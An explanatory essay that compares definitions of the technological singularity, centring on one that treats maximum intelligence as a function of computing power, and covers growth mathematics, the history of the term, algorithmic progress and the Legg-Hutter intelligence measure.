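# Defining the technological singularity by intelligence and computing power, compared with other definitions

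## What a singularity is in mathematics, and how technology took the word

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in the development of technology. One definition, called the compute-based definition here, places it at the point where the maximum intelligence an agent can have begins to rise sharply with the computing power available to it. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, whether a person or a program. More familiar definitions place the singularity at the arrival of machines more intelligent than any human, at the start of runaway self-improvement by such machines, or in a period when technology changes too fast for people to follow. These are all events in time, so anyone who uses these definitions has to forecast when they will happen, and the forecast depends on investment, politics and luck as much as on intelligence. The compute-based definition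 specifies an amount of computing power instead of a date. It is a claim about how much intelligence a given amount of computation can support, which could be true even if nobody ever built the machines.

People now disagree about whether the singularity has already started, partly because they disagree about what the word means. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026 to expect rapid change. He published the speech in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), where he wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". A month later, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported the same view among Silicon Valley's leaders and explained the word as a turning point when AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has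 reposted *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay from The Technium, with a note that the singularity is an illusion which will always seem about to happen, so he and Clark could disagree about whether it has begun even if they agreed on every fact about current AI.

### A curve that reaches infinity and a curve that never does

In mathematics, a singularity is, in the simplest case, a point at which a function has no finite value. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives a standard example, 1/(1 − t), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If t is time, the function equals 1 at t = 0, 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999. At t = 1 the formula divides by zero, so the function has no value. Walsh compares this hyperbolic growth with the exponential growth of 2^t, which doubles with each unit of time and is just under 2 at t = 0.999. It eventually exceeds any given number, but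 its value and slope are finite at every time t.

The exponential and the hyperbola differ in their doubling times. The exponential takes one unit of time for every doubling, so infinitely many doublings need infinite time. The hyperbola goes from 1 to 2 in half a unit, from 2 to 4 in a quarter, and from 4 to 8 in an eighth. Those intervals add up to exactly 1, so the curve doubles infinitely many times before t = 1. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, writes that a literal singularity requires doubling times that shrink to zero. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the doubling times must also have a finite sum. The doubling times of 2^(t²) fall towards zero, yet the function has a finite value at every date. Felten allows for such cases when he notes that ordinary super-exponential growth produces no literal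 singularity.

A single equation covers both of Walsh's curves. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) discusses a model in which knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential if φ = 1 and slower if φ is below 1. If φ is above 1, X goes to infinity at a finite time, which is t = 1/(g(φ − 1)) if X starts at 1. With g = 1, setting φ = 2 gives Walsh's hyperbola, with its singularity at t = 1, and setting φ = 1.1 moves the singularity to t = 10.

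Some economists rule out any φ above 1 because it would imply infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, because a model can fit the present and the near future well and then fail close to the singular date, where factors it leaves out take over. On this reading, the infinity is a sign that some change of regime lies ahead and need not be taken literally.

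Felten finds that virtually nothing in nature or society has grown faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment under the post, replying that human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Exponential growth would have kept the same percentage rate throughout. Christiano did not expect the rates to keep rising indefinitely either, but thought that most people would call a large enough increase a singularity.

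### Why an exponential has no corner

Many who predict a technological singularity, as Walsh observes, argue only for exponential growth. That leaves them without a date to point to. On ordinary axes an exponential does look flat for a long while and then seems to turn upwards, and Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the book *The Singularity Is Near*, labels the turn on a chart as the "knee of the curve", the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable. The curve has no such place. The reason takes one line of algebra:

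2^(t + s) = 2^s × 2^t

Sliding the curve 2^t to the left by s units has the same effect as multiplying every height by 2^s, so each stretch of the curve is a vertically scaled copy of every other stretch of the same length. On a plot from t = 0 to t = 10, the curve appears to take off at around t = 7. On a plot from t = 0 to t = 20, it appears to take off at around t = 17, and everything up to t = 10 looks flat because the curve's height there is at most about a thousandth of the height of the plot.

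Even if a rule places the bend where the slope passes 1, its position depends on the units. If a growing sum of money is counted in cents instead of dollars, the curve passes that point nearly seven doublings earlier. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, makes the same case with a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications and an exponential is a straight line with no bend. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart of progress in 1800 and finding that the singularity was due that year.

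The hyperbola 1/(1 − t), by contrast, still has no value at t = 1 after being multiplied by a hundred. On a logarithmic axis, it still rises without limit as t approaches 1 from below.

Modis, a physicist and severe critic of Kurzweil, allows one way to keep the idea of a knee, which is to define it as the time when a growing process starts to have serious effects on society. He calls that definition subjective and very uncertain. It also means that the knee can't be located from the curve alone, because it depends on those effects on society.

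The compute-based definition has the same problem, with computing power on the horizontal axis. If maximum intelligence were a simple exponential function of computing power, it would not begin to rise sharply at any particular point. The definition therefore needs either a curve whose behaviour changes somewhere or a stated rule for where "sharply" starts.

### From an obituary to a bestseller

The word entered discussions of technology through a memorial essay, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), written after the mathematician's death the year before. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about how accelerating technology and changes in human life give "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life in its familiar form could not go on. Later writers usually quote the sentence as von Neumann's own, but the wording is Ulam's,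 and he neither dates the conversation nor elaborates on it. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function of a complex variable settles towards neither a finite value nor infinity, unlike 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Both men knew the technical term well, but nothing in the memoir shows that they meant it in this strict sense.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that would follow once machines could design better machines than people can, but he did not call it a singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, combined the two ideas. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-backed symposium, quotes both Ulam and Good and treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event. Sandberg credits this paper with coining the term,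 though *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) dates Vinge's first use of the full phrase to 1988 and of the concept to 1983. Kurzweil's 2005 book then popularized the word and broadened its meaning to a future period of very rapid technological change.

Ulam's sentence is so short that each of these writers can read his own view into it. Kurzweil reads it as an observation that progress is exponential, though it doesn't state that. Vinge thinks von Neumann still meant normal progress, without superhuman minds. Modis stresses the word "appearance" and takes the remark as a hint at an illusion.

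Writers also disagree about where the metaphor came from. According to Felten, Vinge took it from mathematics. Kelly traces it to black holes, as does the computer scientist Amnon Eden, who explicitly rejects the mathematical origin in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016). The two origins are related, because the equations of general relativity give infinite density and curvature at the centre of a black hole, which is a mathematical singularity in a physical theory. But much of the writing on technology draws instead on the event horizon, the boundary around the centre from behind which no light escapes. Nothing has to be infinite there, and the horizon hides events only from observers who stay outside. A traveller falling through it need not notice anything special.

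Prediction can also fail without an infinity or a horizon. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points", such as a watershed between two valleys, where an imperceptible push determines the outcome.

### Two ways of sorting the meanings

The many uses of the word "singularity" irritated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who divided them into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school has a core claim and a strong claim.

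| School and main advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new inventions with fair precision |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could foresee what a superhuman one will do, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable |
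| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence |

Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This prediction contradicts the Event Horizon school simply by being a prediction about that period. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion school, because it assumes that progress would keep its old pace after much faster minds had taken over the work.

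Yudkowsky also objects to definitions that come with no argument. The futurists who called themselves Extropians once defined the singularity as the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it slows. Yudkowsky asks what is supposed to follow from that. The same question applies to the compute-based definition. It picks out a point on a curve, and the point deserves a name only if there is some reason to think that it exists and that passing it would matter.

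Sandberg counted nine meanings two years later. They include a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and literally infinite progress, which he thought few if any people find plausible. His three main groups match Yudkowsky's schools. None of the nine is about intelligence as a function of computing power.

Yudkowsky wanted the meanings kept apart, but Eden looked for what the careful accounts have in common and expressed it as acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, computations per second per dollar, or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, whether it takes hours or decades. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores are no longer meaningful. These minds may be machines or technologically enhanced people, which Eden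 treats as two very different scenarios that are both called a singularity.

The formula excludes some views. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity, since on a cosmic scale the next step would be no more important than earlier ones. But the formula does not determine whether Clark or Kelly is right, because it allows many quantities and sets no threshold for any of them.

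### What a usable definition must supply

To settle a dispute like that, a definition has to specify a quantity, a variable that the quantity changes with, and a criterion that picks out the point. If the answer depends on who is watching, the definition also has to specify an observer. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter comes close to this in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where he defines a singularity as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time". The variable is time, and the criterion is that the change is infinite. The definition leaves the quantity open, and the choice matters because minds that run faster are not necessarily more intelligent. It also calls the quantity "observable" without saying who observes it.

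*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The strong definition avoids disputes about how high intelligence must rise to count, because a quantity approaching infinity passes every level anyone could propose. But Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict sense, in which case no machine could meet the definition, however capable. Hutter would accept an approximation, such as a planet converted entirely into the most efficient computers that physics allows, but people would then have to agree on a threshold again.

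Kurzweil's account shows most clearly why a definition of the singularity should name an observer. He concedes that growth rates will stay finite and that history will appear to rupture from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". Without that observer, his singularity is a steep part of an exponential curve, and any part of an exponential curve can look steep if the axes are scaled to make it so.

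The compute-based definition treats maximum intelligence as a function of computing power and places the singularity where that function begins to rise sharply. This criterion is still loose, and the definition does not include an observer.

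## The definition by maximum intelligence and computing power

To state the compute-based definition exactly, let I(a) be a score for the intelligence of an agent a, and let c(a) be the computing power that the agent requires. Maximum intelligence is the highest score among all the agents that fit within an amount of computing power C:

M(C) = max { I(a) : c(a) ≤ C }

The singularity is the value of C at which M begins to rise sharply on this curve. A different score can change the curve's shape, so the definition presupposes one particular score.

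M never falls as C grows, because an agent with more computing power than it needs can leave the rest idle. If every score is finite, M is finite for any finite C, because only finitely many programs that behave differently can run within C operations, and one of them has the highest score. M(C) therefore can't go to infinity at a finite value of C, as the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) does at t = 1. Intelligence could become infinite at a definite date only if computing power did too.

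C also needs a clear definition. Training a model takes some total number of operations, and running it takes more, at some rate per second. Some models take many operations to train but few to run, so their position on the horizontal axis depends on whether c(a) measures training or running.

Whether intelligence explodes also depends on what counts as one agent. Hutter imagines a society of software minds that spends all its extra computing power on adding inhabitants. Each individual has no more computing power than before, so individual intelligence stays bounded even if the algorithms improve. The society as a whole has much more, and its intelligence might explode if it counts as one agent. Hutter doubts that it would. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but it isn't obvious that the effect continues at any size, and he sees no clear correlation between the number of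 individuals making a decision and the intelligence of the result.

### Earlier work on the same question

The wording of the compute-based definition has no established author. Hutter comes closest to it when he considers what explodes if computing power grows without limit in a finite time. Speed explodes by definition, but intelligence increases only if the algorithm puts the added computing power "to good use", and many algorithms don't. They give better answers the longer they run, but on realistic learning problems they level off below the best possible result. Hutter still uses time as his variable, however, and does not define the singularity as a point on the computing-power axis.

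The idea of a best agent for a given machine is older than M(C). In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian argued that perfect rationality is the wrong goal for AI, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program that is rational only in principle will find the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. They proposed bounded optimality instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. Plotting the bounded-optimal program's score for machines of every size would give M(C), except that a score for general intelligence has to cover many environments.

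In *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence*, the research group AI Impacts raised the question of the curve's slope, or how much an additional unit of hardware would add to the abilities of a general AI. The group listed evidence that might help answer it, such as the performance of existing software and the relation between brain size and intelligence, but had not investigated the question.

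Other definitions sound similar but track intelligence over time. Walsh defines the singularity as the point in time at which people build a machine that can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. Eden's *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) suggests that a graph of average intelligence might show "some form of radical discontinuity" if superintelligence emerges. Such a graph could jump because computing power had jumped, even if M(C) rose gently throughout.

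### The best possible agent, the best known agent and a single agent

The formula for M(C) takes a maximum over "all agents". This phrase can mean every agent that could exist, which gives the best-possible curve; every agent that somebody knows how to build, which gives the best-known curve; or one particular agent at various levels of computing power, which gives the single-agent curve.

The best-possible curve is a timeless fact about algorithms, like the number of primes below a million. People can discover where its onset lies but can't move it. They can also pass the onset without noticing if they have enough hardware but haven't found the program. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the general situation, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone develops the software.

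In chess, hardware good enough for a world-champion program was on sale before anyone had the program. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with the help of 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment with a much later program, Stockfish 8. Stockfish played 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs, with a limit on the number of positions it could search. It reached Kasparov's rating at a speed equivalent to 68 million instructions per second. An ordinary desktop processor from 1994, three years before Kasparov's defeat, manages about 70 million.

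Even Stockfish gives only a lower limit for the best-possible curve. A commenter on the post pointed out that the experiment sets no upper limit, and that nobody had ruled out perfect chess on a machine built from vacuum tubes. The author guessed that returns were diminishing and that later programs would not do much better on such slow machines. A better program would raise the known lower limit, but showing that M(C) is no higher requires ruling out every program that nobody has written yet. The best-possible curve could therefore have an onset far below the computing power of today's machines without anyone knowing.

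The best-known curve changes with the date, so its full notation is M(C, t). People can reach its onset by acquiring more computing power or by finding better algorithms, which lower the computing power the onset requires. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better algorithms cut the training computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. If the whole curve shifted at that rate, an onset at 10^26 operations would move to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

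The rate is disputed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates it at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, based on the models that had used the least compute so far to reach each level of capability. These figures apply to catching up with levels that some model has already reached. The compute needed to go beyond those levels may fall more slowly.

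Better algorithms also change the curve's shape. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models of two designs, the transformer and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some innovations even do harm at small scales. Similarly, a neural-network program in the chess experiment needed about twice Stockfish's computing power to play equally well on an old processor, although programs of its kind can beat classical ones on modern hardware.

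Differences like these can give the best-known curve a bend that no single algorithm's curve has. Suppose that one algorithm improves slowly with computing power and performs better below 10^24 operations, while another improves quickly and performs better above that point. Each algorithm's curve is a straight line, but the best-known curve follows whichever line is higher, so it bends upwards at 10^24 operations. The bend appears only when someone invents the second algorithm, so an onset can suddenly appear at an amount of computing power that people passed years earlier.

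The difference between the best-known curve and the best-possible curve is clearest when computing power is fixed. Davidson considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that capabilities surge while computing power hardly grows. At a fixed C, the best-known curve would rise sharply towards the best-possible curve, which would not move. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion with fixed computing power implausible, even with improved algorithms. Since better algorithms can at most close the gap between the curves at a fixed C, Hutter is right if the gap is small, but nobody knows how large it is.

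The single-agent curve is the easiest to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents increasingly large budgets of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes, and recorded how much more they could do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one simulated cyberattack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Whoever pays for the tokens can move an agent past this kind of onset in an afternoon and back below it the next day by changing the budget, and another agent will have a different onset or none.

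At a given amount of computing power, the single-agent curve is never above the best-known curve, which is never above the best-possible curve. The phrase "the maximum intelligence an agent can have" most naturally describes the best-possible curve, but researchers can measure only the other two.

### What counts as a sharp rise

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) urged people who disagree about an intelligence explosion to write their positions as curves relating investment to output, so that the consequences can be calculated. The two invented curves below do this by relating maximum intelligence to C, the total number of operations used in training.

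| Training computation (operations) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 22 | 20 |
| 10^24 | 24 | 22 |
| 10^26 | 26 | 60 |
| 10^28 | 28 | 62 |

Curve A gains 1 point for every factor of ten. This fits an argument, which Yudkowsky sets out but does not accept, that most interesting tasks require exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. Curve B also gains 1 point per factor of ten up to 10^24 operations, then (60 − 22)/2 = 19 points per factor of ten up to 10^26, and then 1 point again. Under the compute-based definition, curve B has a singularity that begins at 10^24 operations, and curve A has none.

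This result depends on measuring the slope per factor of ten. Measured per operation, curve B becomes less steep at 10^24. The gain over the next stretch is 19 times the gain over the previous one, but the next stretch contains 100 times as many operations, so the average gain per operation falls to about a fifth. A logarithmic axis suits computing power because budgets tend to grow by multiplication, but it is a choice, and the definition has to include it.

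The simplest criterion for "sharply" is a threshold for the slope. If the threshold is 5 points per factor of ten, the onset on curve B is at 10^24 and curve A has no onset. If it is half a point, both curves are steep from the start, and if it is 20 points, neither curve is ever steep. The curves give no reason to choose one threshold over another.

Measuring the change in slope avoids some of this, because it compares the curve with its own past. Curve B's slope becomes 19 times as large, and would still do so if every score were multiplied by ten. But a curve with scores of 20, 20.02 and 20.40 passes the same test at the same place, although its scores barely rise. Someone also has to decide how large a change in slope counts as sharp. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown 90% faster since April 2024. That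 is a sharp change if the cut-off is 1.5 times the old slope, but not if it is twice the old slope.

Statistics can help establish that a bend exists. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits rival curves, such as a straight line and a hyperbola, to past results and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. Both analyses plot results against time, though, so the bend could come from faster growth in computing power or from new algorithms, even if M(C) has no steep stretch. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

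A jump criterion for M(C) needs a minimum height and a maximum width, because every rise in M(C) is a jump. Operations come in whole numbers, and M changes only when a better program first fits within the limit, so the best-possible curve is a staircase up close. Even a curve that looks like A from a distance rises in tiny jumps. The criterion is therefore more arbitrary than it seems, although in mathematics a curve either has a break at a point or doesn't. Four values are also too few to apply the criterion to curve B, whose 38-point rise could be spread evenly between 10^24 and 10^26 or happen all at once near the end. In the second case, the onset would be close to 10^26.

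Some processes do have a natural threshold. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The neutron level settles down when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1. Enrico Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers of bricks. At k = 1.0006, the pile's output doubled every two minutes.

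The value 1 is special for the pile because neutrons produce more neutrons. M(C) has no such loop, because it gives only the intelligence that an amount of computing power can support. It leaves out anything the resulting agents do to obtain more computing power or design better agents. Its slope therefore has no critical value of its own, and anyone who uses the compute-based definition has to choose a threshold and justify it by something that happens there.

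### From an amount of computing power to a date

An onset is an amount of computing power, so it yields a date only in combination with a forecast of how computing power will grow. If the present amount is C₀, the onset is C* and computing power multiplies by g each year, the wait in years is

t = log(C*/C₀) / log g

The same formula gives the length of the steep stretch. Curve B's jump requires a hundredfold increase in computing power. If computing power grows fourfold a year, this takes log 100 / log 4, or about 3.3 years. At tenfold growth it takes 2 years. At 1.5-fold growth it takes more than 11 years, and people living through it might not call it a jump. Curve A would need 38 further factors of ten in computing power to gain the same 38 points, which would take 63 years at fourfold growth.

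The actual growth rate of C depends on what C means. If C is the computation used to train frontier language models, it grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. If C is the world's total AI computing capacity, it grows 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the same increase takes 3.9 years.

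The starting value, C₀, is also uncertain. The highest estimate of training computation in a chart from Our World in Data is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But about half of the notable models in the underlying database have no figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. If computation grows fourfold a year, a tenfold error in C₀ moves the date by 1.7 years.

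The onset is much harder to estimate. Yudkowsky recalls that the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated in 1988 that a computer would match the human brain at a hundred trillion operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec had predicted, but they lacked the software to match the brain. So even if his figure was right for the best-possible curve, it was wrong for the best-known curve of 2008. Yudkowsky adds that even if only hardware mattered, the amount required would be far more uncertain than Moore's law. If the onset could only be placed between 10^28 and 10^34 operations, its date would be uncertain by ten years even with steady fourfold annual growth.

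On the best-known curve, the onset also moves, because better algorithms reduce the computing power required. If computing power grows fourfold a year and the requirement falls sixfold, the gap shrinks by a factor of 24 each year. A hundredfold gap then closes in 1.4 years, instead of 3.3 with growth in computing power alone. The two rates may not be independent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing power also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in computing power slows algorithmic progress too. Suppose growth in computing power drops from fourfold to twofold a year. The hundredfold gap would close in 1.9 years if algorithms kept improving at the old rate, but in 2.9 years if their progress also slowed to half its former exponential rate.

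## Whether a sharp rise depends on how intelligence is measured

The compute-based definition depends on a steep stretch in the curve of intelligence against computing power, but somebody has to choose the score used for intelligence. Two scores can rank every agent in the same order and still put the steep stretch in different places, or one can have a steep stretch while the other has none. Better measurement can't answer this objection, because someone who knew exactly which agent was best at every level of computing power would still not know how far apart to score them.

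Curve A, for instance, has no onset. Replacing each of its scores M with 2^M preserves the ranking, but each 2-point step in M now multiplies the score by four. Curve B loses its jump under another rescaling, which adds 2 to every score up to 22, compresses the interval from 22 to 60 to a nineteenth of its length, and shifts the scores above 60 down so that the pieces join.

| Training computation (operations) | Curve A | Curve A rescaled by 2^M | Curve B | Curve B compressed |
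|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 22 | 4.2 million | 20 | 22 |
| 10^24 | 24 | 16.8 million | 22 | 24 |
| 10^26 | 26 | 67.1 million | 60 | 26 |
| 10^28 | 28 | 268.4 million | 62 | 28 |

The compressed curve B is identical to curve A, although no agent has become better or worse at anything. The slope of the rescaled curve A quadruples from each stretch to the next, so the curve keeps passing any test that requires the slope to triple. In general, a suitable change of scale turns any smooth, always-rising curve into any other such curve.

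The same doubt applies to apparent jumps in language models' scores, and it arises even in chess, where everyone agrees on who beats whom. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. In the underlying model, the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. If the best program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line while its strength grows exponentially, and the results of the games don't show which description is right.

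Hutter has a more extreme example, also from chess. He counts perfect play as intelligence 1 and supposes that at each time t before 1 the best program has intelligence t. Its score approaches 1 and never explodes. If intelligence is instead measured by 1/(1 − I), where I is the old score, programs at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 score 10, 100 and 1,000. The best program's score now goes to infinity as t approaches 1, though every program plays the same moves as before. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for grading AI systems in levels, includes a scale that rises by equal steps whenever the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by the same factor. The three programs are evenly spaced on that scale, so their progress is steady, whereas it slows on the first scale and explodes on the second.

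Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at t. Someone who has watched a tiny advantage decide every game might not share this intuition about chess programs.

### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

If one intelligence score had an independent justification, researchers could not arbitrarily replace it with another. The best-known candidate for such a score comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which takes an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and makes each part precise.

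At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Rewards represent goals, so an environment of chess games can reward wins. The agent's success in an environment μ, written V, is its expected total reward over the whole interaction. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V never exceeds 1 either.

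For the "wide range", they take every such environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, including environments with an element of chance. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They measure the complexity of an environment, K(μ), by the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. The intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum of its success everywhere:

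Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on their measure. Deep Blue does badly because it plays only chess. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

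The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ can't exceed 1. AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far and weights each by its simplicity. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, provided that rewards in the distant future count for little. Their proof uses an agent that looks up AIXI's first moves in a stored table. If Υ is the score, M(C) rises towards AIXI's level as computing power grows but never reaches it.

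A ceiling limits how long a sharp rise can last, but it doesn't prevent one from starting. Suppose "sharp" means a gain of at least 0.1 for every tenfold increase in computing power. Since the scale is 1 unit long, M(C) can rise sharply for at most ten tenfold increases in total. Computing power would grow ten-billionfold over that range, which could still leave room for a very large change in ability.

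*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that Υ does not account for how much computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter leave this out on purpose, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. The omission suits the compute-based definition, which already has computing power on its horizontal axis, so a score that also rewarded efficiency would count computing power twice. Hutter's AIXItl, a bounded variant of AIXI, limits the length of the programs it considers and how long they can run in each turn, so it is closer to the kind of agent that M(C) describes.

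### Tic-tac-toe and chess

M(C) can level off, as it does in a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe. The best strategy there never loses, and no agent can behave more intelligently than one that follows it. There are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board, so a cheap computer can check them all. M(C) therefore reaches its maximum at a tiny amount of computing power and stays flat beyond it.

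Chess also has a best strategy. A program could find it by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. Hutter calls this infeasible in practice, although he allows that the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player. He thinks it probably doesn't contain enough for a perfect Go player, and it is easy to invent even harder games. For such a game, M(C) has a ceiling that no real agent reaches, and we can't tell from the ceiling alone whether the curve rises towards it steadily or in one steep stretch.

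Rescaling can't remove these ceilings. It can change the score for perfect play, or make it infinite as 1/(1 − I) does, but it can't make an agent better than perfect at tic-tac-toe.

It is much less clear whether the real world has a ceiling that matters. Hutter thinks the world may be so rich that intelligence has no limit in any useful sense. Even if Υ is the right measure, he doesn't know where people stand on it. If they are far below AIXI, there is room for something that looks like an explosion, but if they are close to it, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but can't rule it out, and he points out that behaviour that once seemed irrational has often turned out to be sensible given the right goal.

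### Problems with the Legg-Hutter measure

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, for the same reason that nobody can run AIXI. Legg and Hutter accept this because they set out to define intelligence, not to test it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) states that the pure definition can't be used to evaluate real agents directly. A test could average results over randomly drawn environments, but then the sample would affect the shape of the curve.

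The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. K(μ) depends on the machine, because an environment that takes a long program on one computer may take a short one on another. Legg and Hutter knew that this could change how agents compare, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter show that it can be large when the machine is unrestricted. For any version of AIXI, they describe an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and always gives the maximum reward otherwise. They then choose a machine on which this environment has almost all the weight. AIXI's score falls close to 0, while agents that take a different first action score close to 1. With other machines, an agent that does nothing can come close to the highest possible score. They conclude that Legg-Hutter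 intelligence is "entirely subjective".

The same method could put an onset at any chosen value of C. If a machine gave 99.9% of the weight to an environment that rewards only solving freshly drawn puzzles that each take 10^24 operations, M(C) would stay near 0 until C reached 10^24 and then rise sharply. Another machine could move the jump to 10^30.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the ones in their proofs unnatural. Their result does not show that two sensible machines would give very different results, but nobody has managed to say which machines are sensible. Requiring a machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still describes the choice as highly nontrivial. A rival measure from the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence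 as efficiency in acquiring new skills, but *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) argues that his formula also depends heavily on the programming language behind it.

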